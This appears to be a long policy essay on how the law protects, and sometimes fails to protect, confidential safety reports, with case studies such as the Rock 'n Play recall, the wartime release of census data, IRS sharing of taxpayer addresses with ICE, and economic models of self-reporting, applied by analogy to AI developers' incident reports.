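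Both courts knew that disclosure might discourage reporting, but they differed over whether a judge should act on that risk without a statute. Other federal judges have mostly been as cautious as the one in Kentucky. The Federal Lawyer (2013) describes how some courts refused to protect hospitals' peer reviews because Congress had passed a law on peer review in 1986 without including a privilege. Brasher's court also refused to create one in 2007, but it ruled for BayCare in 2024 because BayCare relied on a privilege that Congress had written into a statute.

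An airline's lawyer cannot assure a pilot that her ASAP report will stay out of court, because that depends on where plaintiffs sue after a crash.

### Congress and the state courts

Most people injured by a product or a hospital sue in state court, so a federal privilege does little unless state judges must apply it. The Supreme Court ruled in a case about a road intersection that Congress can require them to.

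Clementina Guillen-Alejandre died in a collision at a junction in Pierce County, Washington, in July 1996. The county had already applied for federal money to make the junction safer. Applicants for this money must identify their dangerous roads, and people injured on those roads could use that information as evidence. Congress therefore barred state and federal courts from ordering disclosure of data compiled or collected to identify the roads, or admitting it in evidence. When Guillen-Alejandre's husband sought records of earlier accidents at the junction, the Washington Supreme Court held that Congress had no power to impose this rule on state courts.

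In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Congress may regulate the roads that carry interstate commerce, and that it could reasonably believe officials would gather better information if it could not be used against them in court. The same reasoning would probably support a federal privilege for AI developers' reports, since developers sell their models across state lines. A state privilege might not keep a developer's report out of an investor's suit under federal securities law, because federal courts apply federal rules of privilege to federal claims.

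The Court also interpreted the road privilege narrowly. The husband could still get accident reports from the sheriff, who had written them for police purposes, but not the copies that the county's public works department had collected for its funding application. The Court understood that Congress had not meant to leave plaintiffs worse off than if the funding programme had never existed.

A statute can also make records privileged without barring regulators from using them in enforcement. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Material that a firm prepares specifically for an inspection, or that the inspectors write, is privileged in every federal and state court until it comes out in a public proceeding. But the board may discipline the firm over what it finds and share the material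 with the Securities and Exchange Commission and some other authorities.

Suppose inspectors ask why an auditor never checked that a client's warehouse contained the goods on its books, and the firm admits in writing that it forgot. The commission can investigate the firm, but investors who lost money when the client collapsed cannot obtain the admission. They can still seek the original audit papers, which will show that nobody checked. This arrangement does little for firms that mainly fear the regulator, but it suits a legislature that trusts the regulator to punish negligence and mainly worries that lawsuits would make firms less frank with inspectors.

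### What an injured person loses

Plaintiffs' lawyers object that privileges hide the best proof of negligence. The trial judge in *Loux v. Baycare Medical Group* (2023) agreed at first, writing that BayCare's "blanket of privilege" would stop any civil rights plaintiff from ever finding colleagues to compare herself with. The overdose patient has a similar problem. Her chart shows that she received ten times the right dose, but her malpractice case would be stronger if she could prove that the hospital knew of the danger. A note that staff had confused the same vials four times that year would help prove this, but it may be in the safety system.

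Defenders of the privilege usually reply that the plaintiff keeps every fact she would have had without the reporting scheme and loses only documents that exist because of the privilege. Brasher pointed out that the fact of an adverse incident is not privileged, so Loux could question the people who made the decisions and ask for other records. The American Medical Association's *Confidential patient safety information threatened in Florida court case* adds that discovery could stifle the information sharing that makes care safer.

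That is partly true. It was not true in Kentucky when Goff died, because malpractice plaintiffs there could normally obtain incident reports and peer reviews, as Scott noted. It was not true in Florida either, where voters had opened such records a year before Congress acted. A broad reading of the Act would have reduced patients' access to records in both states, which helps to explain why their courts resisted it. The privilege may make root cause analyses franker, but many would exist without the Act, since the main body that accredits American hospitals expects one after a serious event.

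Access to the facts can also help a plaintiff much less than access to the document. Jones could question the one caregiver who was with her, but perhaps years after the fall and with no memory of her own to check the answers against. She got a written account from the day of the fall only because a Kentucky regulation required the hospital to track incidents. Without that regulation, her access to the facts would have been of almost no use to her.

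A Canadian statute makes cockpit voice recordings privileged unless a court finds that the public interest in the proper administration of justice outweighs the privilege. In March 2015 an Air Canada jet struck the ground short of the runway at Halifax in a snowstorm. Everyone survived, but passengers sued the airline, the manufacturer Airbus and others. Airbus asked for the cockpit voice recording, which the Transportation Safety Board of Canada held. The judge listened to it in private and found that the pilots could not remember parts of what they had said. He released it to the parties on condition that they keep it confidential.

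In *Transportation Safety Board v. Carroll-Byrne* (2022), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order, accepting the judge's view that such a limited release would do little harm to aviation safety. US law has a similar test for cockpit recordings. Under Title 49, a party can obtain a recording that the NTSB has not published only if the party could not otherwise get a fair trial, and the judge must confine the recording to the case.

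Under a test like Canada's, Jones would have had a strong claim to the factual pages of the root cause analysis even without the incident report. Bisig found no such exception in the federal Act, even for a plaintiff who shows need.

This flexibility makes it harder to predict which records a court will protect. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court refused to let judges balance interests case by case when it protected conversations with psychotherapists, because patients could not speak freely without knowing in advance what would stay private. That concern applies more strongly to voluntary safety reports than to cockpit recordings. Pilots have to talk to each other to fly the aircraft, so the risk of disclosure is unlikely to silence them, but an engineer can leave a mistake out of a report.

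England applies a balancing test even to what witnesses say in confidence, but the test is hard to satisfy. The Health and Care Act 2022 set up the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which studies safety problems in health care without assigning blame. The Act protects material the body holds for an investigation in a "safe space", and unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. An injured patient or a coroner who wants the material must persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the risk of deterring future witnesses and any harm to safer care. The body can disclose material itself to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients.

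The safe space covers what the investigators hold but not the hospital's own files, so a patient can still ask the hospital for her notes. English hospitals also have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients when care has caused significant harm and to tell them truthfully what they know about it. An English hospital would have had to tell Jones what it knew about her fall, even if she never sued.

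## Confidentiality from the public and the warnings it delays

An English hospital must tell an injured patient what it knows, but it has no such duty to patients who might be injured later. People who have not yet been harmed usually learn of a danger from an official warning or from a journalist who obtained the company's report through a public-records request. Exemptions in public-records law can keep the report from the journalist, and Congress has also slowed official warnings about consumer products.

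Suppose a reporter uses FOIA to ask the State Department for the notice in which Anthropic described its model's visa applications. The department has 20 working days to answer, though agencies often take much longer. If the notice may contain confidential business information, a 1987 executive order requires the department to tell Anthropic and consider its objections. Anthropic can then sue to stop the release. The reporter can also sue to get the notice, in which case the department has to justify whatever it withheld.

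A public-records exemption determines only whether a journalist can get the notice through a records request. The department may still act on the notice or pass it to a prosecutor, and a plaintiff can still demand Anthropic's copy.

### Three ways to refuse a request

Companies rely most on FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. According to a summary of *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* by the consumer group Public Citizen, courts for decades treated information as confidential if its release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information again.

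The Supreme Court abandoned the harm test in 2019. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store received in food stamps. A trial judge ordered the release because she doubted that competitors could use the figures to do substantial harm. FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) recounts that the department did not appeal, so a grocers' trade association did. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for six justices, found that the word "confidential" does not require proof of harm. According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the exemption applies at least where the owner customarily and actually keeps the information private and the government has assured the owner of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary.

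Justice Stephen Breyer wanted to keep a milder harm test because he feared that the public would lose information for reasons no better than "convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia". The ruling makes safety reports easier to withhold. A developer's incident reports meet the Court's definition of confidential if the developer keeps them secret and the agency promises to keep them private.

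The developer might still lose, because the information must also be commercial or financial. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington held that information about the suppliers of an execution drug was not commercial merely because its release might hurt their business. By the same reasoning, an embarrassing account of a model's misbehaviour may fall outside the exemption. A 2016 amendment to FOIA, which did not apply to the newspaper's older request, also requires agencies to release exempt information unless another law forbids it or they foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), another appeals court held that the harm must be to the company's commercial or financial interests, which partly restores the test that Gorsuch had rejected.

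Congress can avoid these arguments by passing a statute that exempts a particular kind of report from disclosure. FOIA's third exemption covers records protected by such statutes, including the census law and CIRCIA, and a requester can then dispute little except whether the document is of the protected kind. Since 2009, a new statute has qualified only if it cites the relevant paragraph of FOIA, so a drafter who writes only that reports "shall be confidential" may fail to trigger the exemption. States can pass their own exemptions, as California has for AI developers' incident reports.

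The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 lets companies, such as power station operators, volunteer information about their security to the Department of Homeland Security, with a written statement that they expect protection. If the department accepts the submission as "protected critical infrastructure information", federal and state agencies must refuse public requests for it. An official who knowingly discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to a year. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it "directly" in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent.

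The word "directly" seems to permit derivative use, and the Act expressly lets agencies and plaintiffs obtain the same facts in other ways. Officials may also use the information to investigate and prosecute crimes. The Act does not cover information that a company submits in a licensing or regulatory proceeding.

A California appeals court found another limit in 2009. Santa Clara County had refused a request for its digital map of land parcels, arguing that Homeland Security had accepted the map as protected information. The court held that the federal restriction binds agencies that receive such information from the department, and that the county, which had submitted the map itself, still had to follow California's public-records law. Similarly, in a 1961 case involving the St. Regis Paper Company, protection for the government's copy of a census form did not extend to the company's own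 copy.

### Consulting the company before warning the public

The 2002 Act allows the government to issue public warnings based on protected information if it conceals the source. Consumer product law makes it harder to warn people, because they usually need to know which product to stop using, and naming the product identifies its maker.

Companies must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates thousands of household products, when they learn that a product may have a dangerous defect. Under section 6(b) of the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), the CPSC must consult a company before publishing information that would let readers readily identify it. The agency must normally send the company a summary and wait at least 15 days. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and its release fair. If the company calls a document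 inaccurate and the CPSC still wants to publish it, the company generally gets at least five more days, in which it can ask a federal judge to block the release.

The company's own defect report has stronger protection. In general, the CPSC may publish it only if the company consents, the two sides agree on a remedy, the agency files a formal complaint about the hazard, or it publishes a finding that public health and safety require disclosure. This restriction does not apply if the CPSC has reasonable cause to believe that the product violates a safety rule.

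These restrictions apply only to publication. The Act lets the CPSC use a company's confidential documents in proceedings against it, and section 6(b) does not stop an injured customer from demanding the defect report from the company in discovery. The Act does make a different kind of report "immune from legal process", the one manufacturers must send the CPSC when a product model has led to several settled or lost lawsuits over deaths or grave injuries.

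### The Rock 'n Play

In October 2009 Fisher-Price, a subsidiary of the toy company Mattel, began selling the Rock 'n Play, a sleeper that held a baby on its back at a 30-degree angle. Paediatricians advised parents to put babies to sleep on a firm, flat surface. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a staff report based on company documents and interviews, describes how the deaths became public.

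The CPSC asked Fisher-Price for a full report on 6 February 2018. Ten days later the company replied that it knew of 14 deaths in the sleeper and eight other cases in which babies had stopped breathing or shown distress. It denied that the product had caused any of them. On the same day, CPSC staff counted 17 deaths, and one official wrote to a colleague that the commissioners would "flip".

On 31 May the CPSC warned parents that babies had died in inclined sleepers and urged them to use the restraints. Because of section 6(b), the alert named neither the Rock 'n Play nor Fisher-Price. The company kept selling the sleeper while the CPSC commissioned a $248,000 study of how babies move when they sleep at an angle.

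The public learned that the product was the Rock 'n Play because of a clerical failure. The CPSC removes companies' names from the injury data it supplies to researchers and journalists. According to CPSC's *Section 6(b) Information Disclosure*, staff improperly sent data to Consumer Reports in December 2017, August 2018 and February 2019. The magazine found at least 29 deaths tied to the Rock 'n Play and asked the CPSC for comment on 1 April 2019. The agency asked the magazine to destroy the data, but the magazine refused.

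That day the CPSC gave Fisher-Price 24 hours to comment on a warning that named the sleeper. It issued the warning on 5 April, citing ten babies, all at least three months old, who had died since 2015 after rolling over. Fisher-Price had offered the day before to stop sales and send owners a new warning label, but the CPSC insisted on a refund option. In Consumer Reports' *Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play Sleeper Should Be Recalled*, the company confirmed that it knew of about 32 deaths since 2009 but denied that the product had caused any. On 12 April it recalled all 4.7 million sleepers. The warning still did not reach everyone. The CPSC has since received reports of eight more deaths, according to Consumer Reports' *Fisher-Price and Kids2 have failed to get dangerous sleepers out*.

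The CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Regarding the 2019 Clearinghouse Data Breach* (2020) attributed the breach to mismanagement and incompetence. It found no evidence that CPSC staff had leaked the data on purpose, as some suspected, or colluded with Consumer Reports. Staff had sent protected business or personal information to 556 recipients since 2010, but the CPSC had reported at most 36.

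The House committee blamed section 6(b) for keeping the public uninformed and thought that, without the mistaken release, the sleeper might still have been on sale in 2021. The committee's own evidence only partly supports this. The CPSC shortened the notice to 24 hours in April 2019 by invoking public health and safety, and it could have done the same in February 2018, when it already knew of 17 deaths. Robert Kaye, its compliance director, told the committee that early results from the study, reports of further deaths and the mistaken release had prompted the sudden warning. The first two would have occurred anyway, although neither side had been planning a recall before the magazine called.

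In 2018 the staff doubted that they had enough data to call the sleeper a substantial hazard, and because of Section 6(b) they did not name the product publicly while they were unsure. Without that restriction, the agency could have told parents how many babies had died in the Rock 'n Play and that it did not yet know why.

### The dispute over repeal

Elliot Kaye, a CPSC commissioner and former chairman, told a congressional hearing in 2019, "People die because of Section 6(b). It is that simple." David Friedman, a former acting head of the federal road safety agency, contrasted the rule with his former agency's freedom to share what it knew, which had helped it press for the recall of millions of Takata airbags. The CPSC can overrule a company's objection and has to give way only if a judge agrees with the company, so Public Citizen's *CPSC Should Be Allowed to Name Deadly Products* overstates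 the rule's effect when it calls it an effective veto for manufacturers.

Delay still does harm, because publicity is the CPSC's fastest tool. The agency usually cannot order a recall without a hearing, and the last case that a company fought to the end ran from August 2012 to August 2021, according to Mondaq's *Bill That Would Have Given CPSC Fast Lane For Ordering Recalls*. Staff therefore tell companies that the agency will issue its own warning if they refuse a recall. A company that has time to object to the warning has less reason to agree to the recall.

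Defenders of section 6(b) argue that early publication can mislead. The law firm Mintz (2020) describes the rule as protecting consumers as well as manufacturers from inaccurate information. The Rock 'n Play case gives them some support. Fisher-Price said that one of the 15 deaths on the CPSC's first list involved another product, and that many of the babies had died with extra bedding in the sleeper. Its consultants calculated that the risk of death was lower than in a crib. CPSC staff rejected the comparison, partly because it left out many handed-down and second-hand cribs. A parent who saw only the number of deaths could not have judged who was right.

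But that parent did not need to resolve the statistical question. She could easily have moved her baby to a flat crib, and a mistaken warning would have hurt mainly Fisher-Price. The case for checking first is stronger when a warning would lead people to give up something valuable, such as a smoke alarm that works in most fires.

Manufacturers also say that confidentiality encourages them to report. This argument is weaker here than in a voluntary system like NASA's, because the law requires defect reports and the CPSC can seek penalties for late ones. Confidentiality may still matter when a company is unsure whether a few complaints amount to a reportable defect. It may report sooner if it does not expect the complaints to be publicized.

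The CPSC proposed to loosen its section 6(b) regulation in February 2014 and revised the proposal in February 2023. It withdrew both versions on 28 August 2025 (CPSC, 2025). President Trump had removed the agency's three Democratic commissioners in May, and a Republican commissioner resigned in August, leaving Peter Feldman as the only commissioner, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls And Recent Enforcement Actions*.

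The Sunshine in Product Safety Act would have repealed section 6(b). Crowell's *New Bills Seek to Repeal Controversial Provision of Product Safety Act* (2021) reported its introduction in April 2021. Its sponsors introduced it again in March 2023, but it did not become law. A House subcommittee took up 12 consumer protection bills in July 2026, and none of the titles listed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairmen Guthrie and Bilirakis Announce Hearing on Legislation* (2026) concerns section 6(b). That November, Jan Schakowsky, a sponsor of the repeal bill, introduced another bill. Her *Schakowsky, Mullin Introduce Legislation to Enhance Consumer Protection, Hold Mega-Corporations Accountable* (2026) describes it as a way to deter violations through higher penalties. Higher penalties may lead companies to report defects sooner, but they do not help the CPSC warn the public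 once it has the report.

### Shortening the delay

Congress has already set deadlines for publishing some product complaints. In 2008 it ordered the CPSC to create a public database of reports from consumers, doctors, public agencies and others. The CPSC must, where practicable, send each complete report to the manufacturer within five business days and publish it no later than ten business days after that. The manufacturer may have its comments published with the report. If someone alleges a serious error, the CPSC can take up to five more days to check. Section 6(b) does not apply to these reports, but it still covers reports that companies file.

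Under the same timetable, Fisher-Price's report of 14 deaths would have become public around mid-March 2018, almost 13 months before the CPSC named the sleeper. The company's denial would have appeared beside it. A fixed date also spares officials from deciding in each case whether they are sure enough to speak. A fixed date would work less well for an AI developer's report of a security flaw, because attackers could use the details before the developer repaired the flaw. The law could set a later date for those details and still require prompt disclosure that the flaw exists.

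Aggregate publication, which reports totals without naming companies, lets researchers and legislators see that a kind of product is dangerous. It protects companies better than a fixed disclosure date does, but it can leave consumers unable to identify the dangerous products. After the May 2018 alert, parents knew that babies had died in inclined sleepers but could not tell whether their own model was involved.

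Section 6(b) lets officials publish at once when a danger is imminent, and this override worked within days when the CPSC finally used it. But the CPSC did not have to use it, and for more than a year did not have to explain its silence. Congress could require the agency to decide whether to warn the public within a set time after learning of a death and, if it decided against a warning, to give its reasons in writing to an inspector general. Under such a rule, officials could still have concluded that the evidence was too weak, but someone outside the agency would have known in February 2018 that they had counted 17 deaths.

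## How legal protections are repealed, overridden or allowed to lapse

Section 6(b) has lasted since 1972, despite repeated bills to repeal it. A company that reports a danger needs protection for as long as the report exists, because a prosecutor or plaintiff may want it years later. No statute can guarantee this, since a later Congress can change it. Officials have also handed over protected data without Congress acting, and a protection can expire if lawmakers miss the deadline to renew it.

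### The wartime suspension of census secrecy

The campaign to open census records began before the United States entered the Second World War. Anderson and Seltzer found that in the autumn of 1939 the FBI proposed letting intelligence agencies see individual answers. The census director, William Lane Austin, organised opposition, and President Roosevelt agreed not to send the bill to Congress. After the 1940 election the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J.C. Capt, revived the idea within days of his confirmation. The Senate passed a version in August 1941, but it stalled in a suspicious House committee. After Pearl Harbor, Capt suggested adding it to a war powers bill, which became law on 27 March 1942.

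Section 1402 of the *Second War Powers Act* (1942) applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law" to any record "now or hereafter in the possession" of the Commerce Department, which included the Census Bureau. The word "now" exposed answers that people and companies had already given under an earlier promise of confidentiality. Roosevelt's regulations required the head of an agency to request the data in writing and explain how the data would help the war. The agency could not use the data for anything else.

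Officials sometimes shared information before the required paperwork was complete. In February 1943 the Treasury asked the Commerce Department for lists of shops so that it could send them posters for war bonds. Commerce replied that the Treasury secretary had to sign the request, but that it was already sending the lists "to avoid delays". The signature arrived almost three weeks later.

Three federal agencies made at least 31 requests between early May and the end of July 1942. Anderson and Seltzer found documents for nine later episodes involving business data. Five concerned mailing lists, and the other four concerned production figures for particular plants. Companies seem to have accepted this as part of the war effort, and most of the data was used for planning and procurement.

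The worst documented release began with a request from Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau. On 4 August 1943 he asked, on behalf of the Secret Service, for the name and location of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, according to Scientific American's *Confirmed*. The Census Bureau answered within seven days. The stated reason was a report that, 17 months earlier, a man on a train to an internment camp had said someone should have the "guts" to kill Roosevelt. The Los Angeles Times (2007) identified him as Juichi Uyemoto and reported that he was already in a mental hospital when Morgenthau made the request. Anderson and Seltzer could not establish whether the Secret Service watched anyone on the list.

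The Census Bureau had admitted supplying neighbourhood figures that helped officials intern Japanese Americans on the West Coast, but for decades it denied releasing names. Anderson and Seltzer found memos showing that it had released names in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, and published them in 2007. Kenneth Prewitt, a former census director, called the evidence convincing. Another former director, Kincannon (2009), objected in *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer* that they had treated disorganised records as a sign of conspiracy. Even if the records were merely disorganised, the harm to the people on the list was the same, because they could not object to a release they knew nothing about. Even Peyton Stapp, one of the government's statistical coordinators, wrote in 1958 that he knew of no earlier case in which confidential data of this sort had gone to law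 enforcement.

Congress restored the old census rules by repealing section 1402 on 31 March 1947. The repealing act contained no instructions about the copies that other agencies held, but the restored rules affected new requests. When the Munitions Board asked for factory data later that year, officials agreed that the bureau would release the data only if the companies waived confidentiality.

### A terrorism exception for education statistics

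In 2001 Congress left the general rule in place but added an exception for one agency. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), part of the Department of Education, surveys students, teachers and colleges, and a 1994 statute protected their answers. Nine days after the attacks of 11 September, the Justice Department sent Congress a draft law that would open these records to terrorism investigations. The first House bill did not mention NCES, but the Senate's did, and the provision became law on 26 October as section 508 of the Patriot Act. It lets the attorney general ask a judge, without the other side present, for identifiable records relevant to a terrorism case. Like section 1402, it covers records the agency already held.

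The White House statistical policy office tried to stop or narrow the provision in September. But its parent, the budget office, raised no concern about statistical confidentiality in the administration's official comments on the two bills in October.

NCES was slow to tell people that its promise had changed. Seltzer and Anderson record in *NCES and the Patriot Act* that they complained to the agency on 3 December 2001 about misleading statements on its website. The site first mentioned section 508 on 12 April 2002, more than five months after the law took effect. Surveys with outdated promises were still going through federal approval that year. From January, one survey did warn people that investigators might use their answers, because the health statistics agency that ran it with NCES had asked for the warning.

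By 25 June 2002 the Justice Department had not asked for any data under section 508. Eight months is too short to show that it never would, and Congress kept the exception when it rewrote the education statistics law later that year. Still, NCES had given up an unqualified promise for a power that investigators had not yet used. Similarly, EIA withdrew its promise to energy companies in 1991, although the Justice Department never took their data.

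The exception was narrow because Congress named the agency it meant. Census records stayed closed, as the Office of Legal Counsel confirmed in 2010.

### Tax records and immigration enforcement

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "information silos", barriers that keep one agency's unclassified records from officials elsewhere in the government. It directed agency heads, as far as the law allowed, to give designated officials prompt access to such records and to drop internal guidance that impeded access. A president can use such an order to cancel a policy like the one EIA adopted in 1980, but not a statute.

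After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of tax files, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing tax records with other agencies except under strict conditions, set out in section 6103 of the tax code. One exception allows the IRS to give law enforcement a taxpayer's address for a non-tax criminal investigation. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to handle such requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Several IRS officials quit over the agreement, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026).

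ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS returned 47,289 records, according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. The tax code requires the requesting agency to supply the taxpayer's address so the IRS can check it has the right person. The IRS's automated system accepted any five-digit or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real postcode.

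The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that two lawsuits over this sharing had different results because they challenged different things. One was against the agreement itself, which the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block on 24 February 2026 because the tax code plainly allows the IRS to disclose an address in response to a valid request.

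The other case challenged the procedure the IRS had used. On 26 February Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who had already blocked that procedure, found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, according to Fortune (2026). On 8 September the appeals court upheld her order blocking it. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the IRS had violated the statute in several ways, "most egregiously" by not requiring a real address. She called the government's argument that the order hampered law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

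ICE can still obtain addresses through valid requests, but the IRS cannot use the bulk procedure. The IRS must also notify the court before making disclosures, under seal if an investigation is secret. These orders are preliminary, pending final judgment.

The statute held up much better than EIA's policy had, but it did not prevent the first release. The appeals judges thought an unlawful disclosure would probably be "difficult or impossible to remedy". The closest thing to a remedy is a separate court order that stops ICE from acting on the IRS data it already has. Fortune reported in February that this order was still in force.

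### The 2015 cyber law runs out

Congress set the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to expire after ten years. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, as a government shutdown began, and Congress revived it on 12 November in the bill that ended the shutdown. That extension ran to 30 January 2026, and the Act lapsed again for a few days before Congress extended it to 30 September 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported the latest extension, to 11 December.

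Almost nobody in the dispute objects to the protections themselves. Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, refuses to support a long renewal without a free speech amendment. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes him as wanting to stop the government from "sending the FBI to Facebook and threatening them". He is angry that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, tried to influence how social media companies moderated posts. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the Act. Peters has sponsored two bills to extend the Act to 2035, and one would also have protected companies that shared information during the first lapse.

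The House has already voted to keep the Act in force through 2035, under Section 1706 of its defence bill. MeriTalk reported that 35 business associations, including groups for banks, airlines and hospitals, asked congressional leaders on 1 November to retain the section. The Senate's defence bill had been stalled since July, when Democrats blocked debate on it because of the war with Iran and the size of the budget.

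Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026) reported that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, started the process for a single bill that would carry stopgap funding and possibly the defence bill. The text of the combined bill was not yet public. The next day, The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reported that negotiators were discussing stopgap funding into late March. If Congress passes a defence bill that keeps section 1706, companies will have protection until 2035. A stopgap could again extend the Act for a few months. If Congress passes neither, the Act will lapse for a third time.

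The evidence that the lapses reduced sharing is weak. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". His members had already decided to share and probably had agreements and routines in place, so they were the companies least likely to stop. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged others from starting. He also noticed fewer alerts from the government, but attributed this to cuts in staff and funding.

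On 12 November Trump's AI task force discussed how to persuade critical industries to report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, CNA reported. The main law that already offered such protection was due to expire a month later.

### What makes a protection last

Under the U.S. Code, the 2015 Act's provisions continue to apply to information that someone obtained under the Act before it expired. A bank that shared details of an attack on 29 September 2025 therefore kept its protection during the shutdown, but one that shared them on 2 October would have the Act's protection only if Congress later covered the gap.

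A clause like this protects against a missed deadline but not against a hostile Congress, which can override it as easily as section 1402 overrode the census law. A contract might protect a company better. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings institutions after Congress withdrew favourable accounting rules that regulators had promised them in exchange for taking over failing competitors. A printed pledge on a reporting form would probably not count as a contract.

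Private remedies matter because the government seldom prosecutes its own officials for obeying it. Officials can be imprisoned under CIPSEA for disclosing statistical data, but the company cannot sue for damages under that statute. A taxpayer can sue the government under the tax code over an unlawful disclosure and recover at least $1,000 for each one. If taxpayers won claims over all of the roughly 42,695 disclosures that Kollar-Kotelly found, the government would owe about $43 million at the $1,000 minimum. The government is not liable if its officials misread the law in good faith.

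People can use a remedy only if they learn of the breach. The families on the 1943 list would have had to wait 64 years to learn of the release, and they would still have lost, because section 1402 made it legal. The order requiring the IRS to notify the court in advance deals with the problem of late discovery, since a judge can now examine a disclosure before it happens.

Destroying identifying details protects people more reliably than any legal rule, because a later government cannot obtain details that no longer exist. Ethelbert Stewart, who ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics in the 1920s, reportedly told a congressman who threatened to subpoena carmakers' figures, "You do, and I'll burn them first." An official who burned records under threat of subpoena today could be prosecuted for obstruction. NASA stays within the law because it routinely returns the strip with the pilot's name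 before anyone has asked for it.

Most regulators could not remove names as NASA does, because they need to know which company had the problem and whether it has happened before. If the FAA had deleted Southwest's name from each disclosure, nobody could have seen that the airline kept repeating its violations. A regulator could keep the name until the company proves it has made the repair, then delete it on a fixed date under an approved schedule for destroying records. The regulator would lose some of the company's history, and a demand for the records that arrived before that date would still succeed.

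Another possibility is to keep reports outside the executive branch. In 1945 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, asked for production figures on individual plants, many of which a business association had collected privately. The Commerce Department was willing to hand over the Census Bureau's own figures but not the association's, because it feared "severe criticism from the Industry", and the Authority withdrew its request. The law did not protect the association's figures, since Section 1402 covered every record the department possessed, but they were safer because the producers could stop supplying them.

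Patient safety organisations, most of them private, hold hospitals' reports on a similar basis today. A president cannot order a private body to share its files, so an agency that wants them has to issue a subpoena, which the holder can contest before a judge. The director of the Bureau of Mines suggested the same route in 1958, when he wanted the Justice Department to subpoena the oil companies instead of taking their survey forms from his files. But a subpoena often succeeds, as the St. Regis Paper Company found when the FTC demanded the company's own copies of its census reports, and the holder needs a privilege to defeat it.

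## Whether protection brings more reports and safer conduct

When the law protects safety disclosures, injured patients lose documents, regulators lose evidence, and parents learn late about a dangerous infant sleeper. Legislators accept these losses because they expect companies to report more and accidents to become rarer. Economists have worked out when a company gains by reporting, and researchers have measured what happened after governments changed the rules in aviation, pollution control and medicine. An increase in reports is the easiest result to count, but more reports do not always bring better information, and better information does not always prevent accidents.

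### When reporting pays

Suppose a company has broken a safety rule and thinks the regulator has a 20% chance of finding out, in which case it would have to pay $50 million. Silence therefore costs it $10 million on average. The company would expect to save money by reporting itself if the penalty for companies that do so were $5 million, but not if it were $20 million.

More inspectors can encourage companies to report, just as a lower penalty for reporting can. If the chance of detection rises to 50%, staying silent costs the company $25 million on average, so it will report even if it then has to pay $20 million. Companies that report still need some discount, because a company that would pay the full $50 million either way gains nothing by coming forward, however many inspectors there are.

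A company deciding whether to report a safety problem has to consider lawsuits as well as fines. Suppose it would be fined $5 million if it reported, and it expects to pay another $7 million in lawsuits because plaintiffs could obtain the report. Reporting would then cost $12 million, and the company will stay silent if it expects silence to cost less. A sanction waiver can therefore fail if plaintiffs can still obtain the report in discovery, and a privilege can fail if it leaves a large fine in place.

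Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that discounts for reporters need not encourage violations. The government can charge reporters the average penalty they would have faced by staying silent, which is $10 million in the example. Suppose the company could have prevented the violation with an $8 million safeguard. It would buy the safeguard, because a violation would cost it $10 million on average whether or not it reported. If reporters paid only $5 million, the company would save money by skipping the safeguard, breaking the rule and reporting. With the $10 million penalty, the government loses no deterrence and no longer has to search for companies that have already come forward.

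The regulator can rarely set the figure this precisely, because the chance of detection differs between companies. If another company has only a 10% chance of discovery, silence costs it $5 million, so it has no financial reason to report if reporting brings a $10 million penalty. The companies that stay silent are therefore the ones with the best-hidden problems. An AI developer whose model misbehaved in a private test might put the chance of discovery near zero and, on financial grounds alone, would report only if reporting cost almost nothing.

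A company also has to know that it has broken the rule before it can report the violation. *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford 2005) adds the cost of an audit to the calculation. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that it has an undiscovered violation, and an audit would cost $2 million. Without an audit, it expects to lose 30% of $10 million, or $3 million. If it audits and reporters pay $5 million, it expects to lose $2 million plus 30% of $5 million, or $3.5 million, so it does not audit. The penalty for reporters would have to fall to about $3.3 million for the audit to pay for itself.

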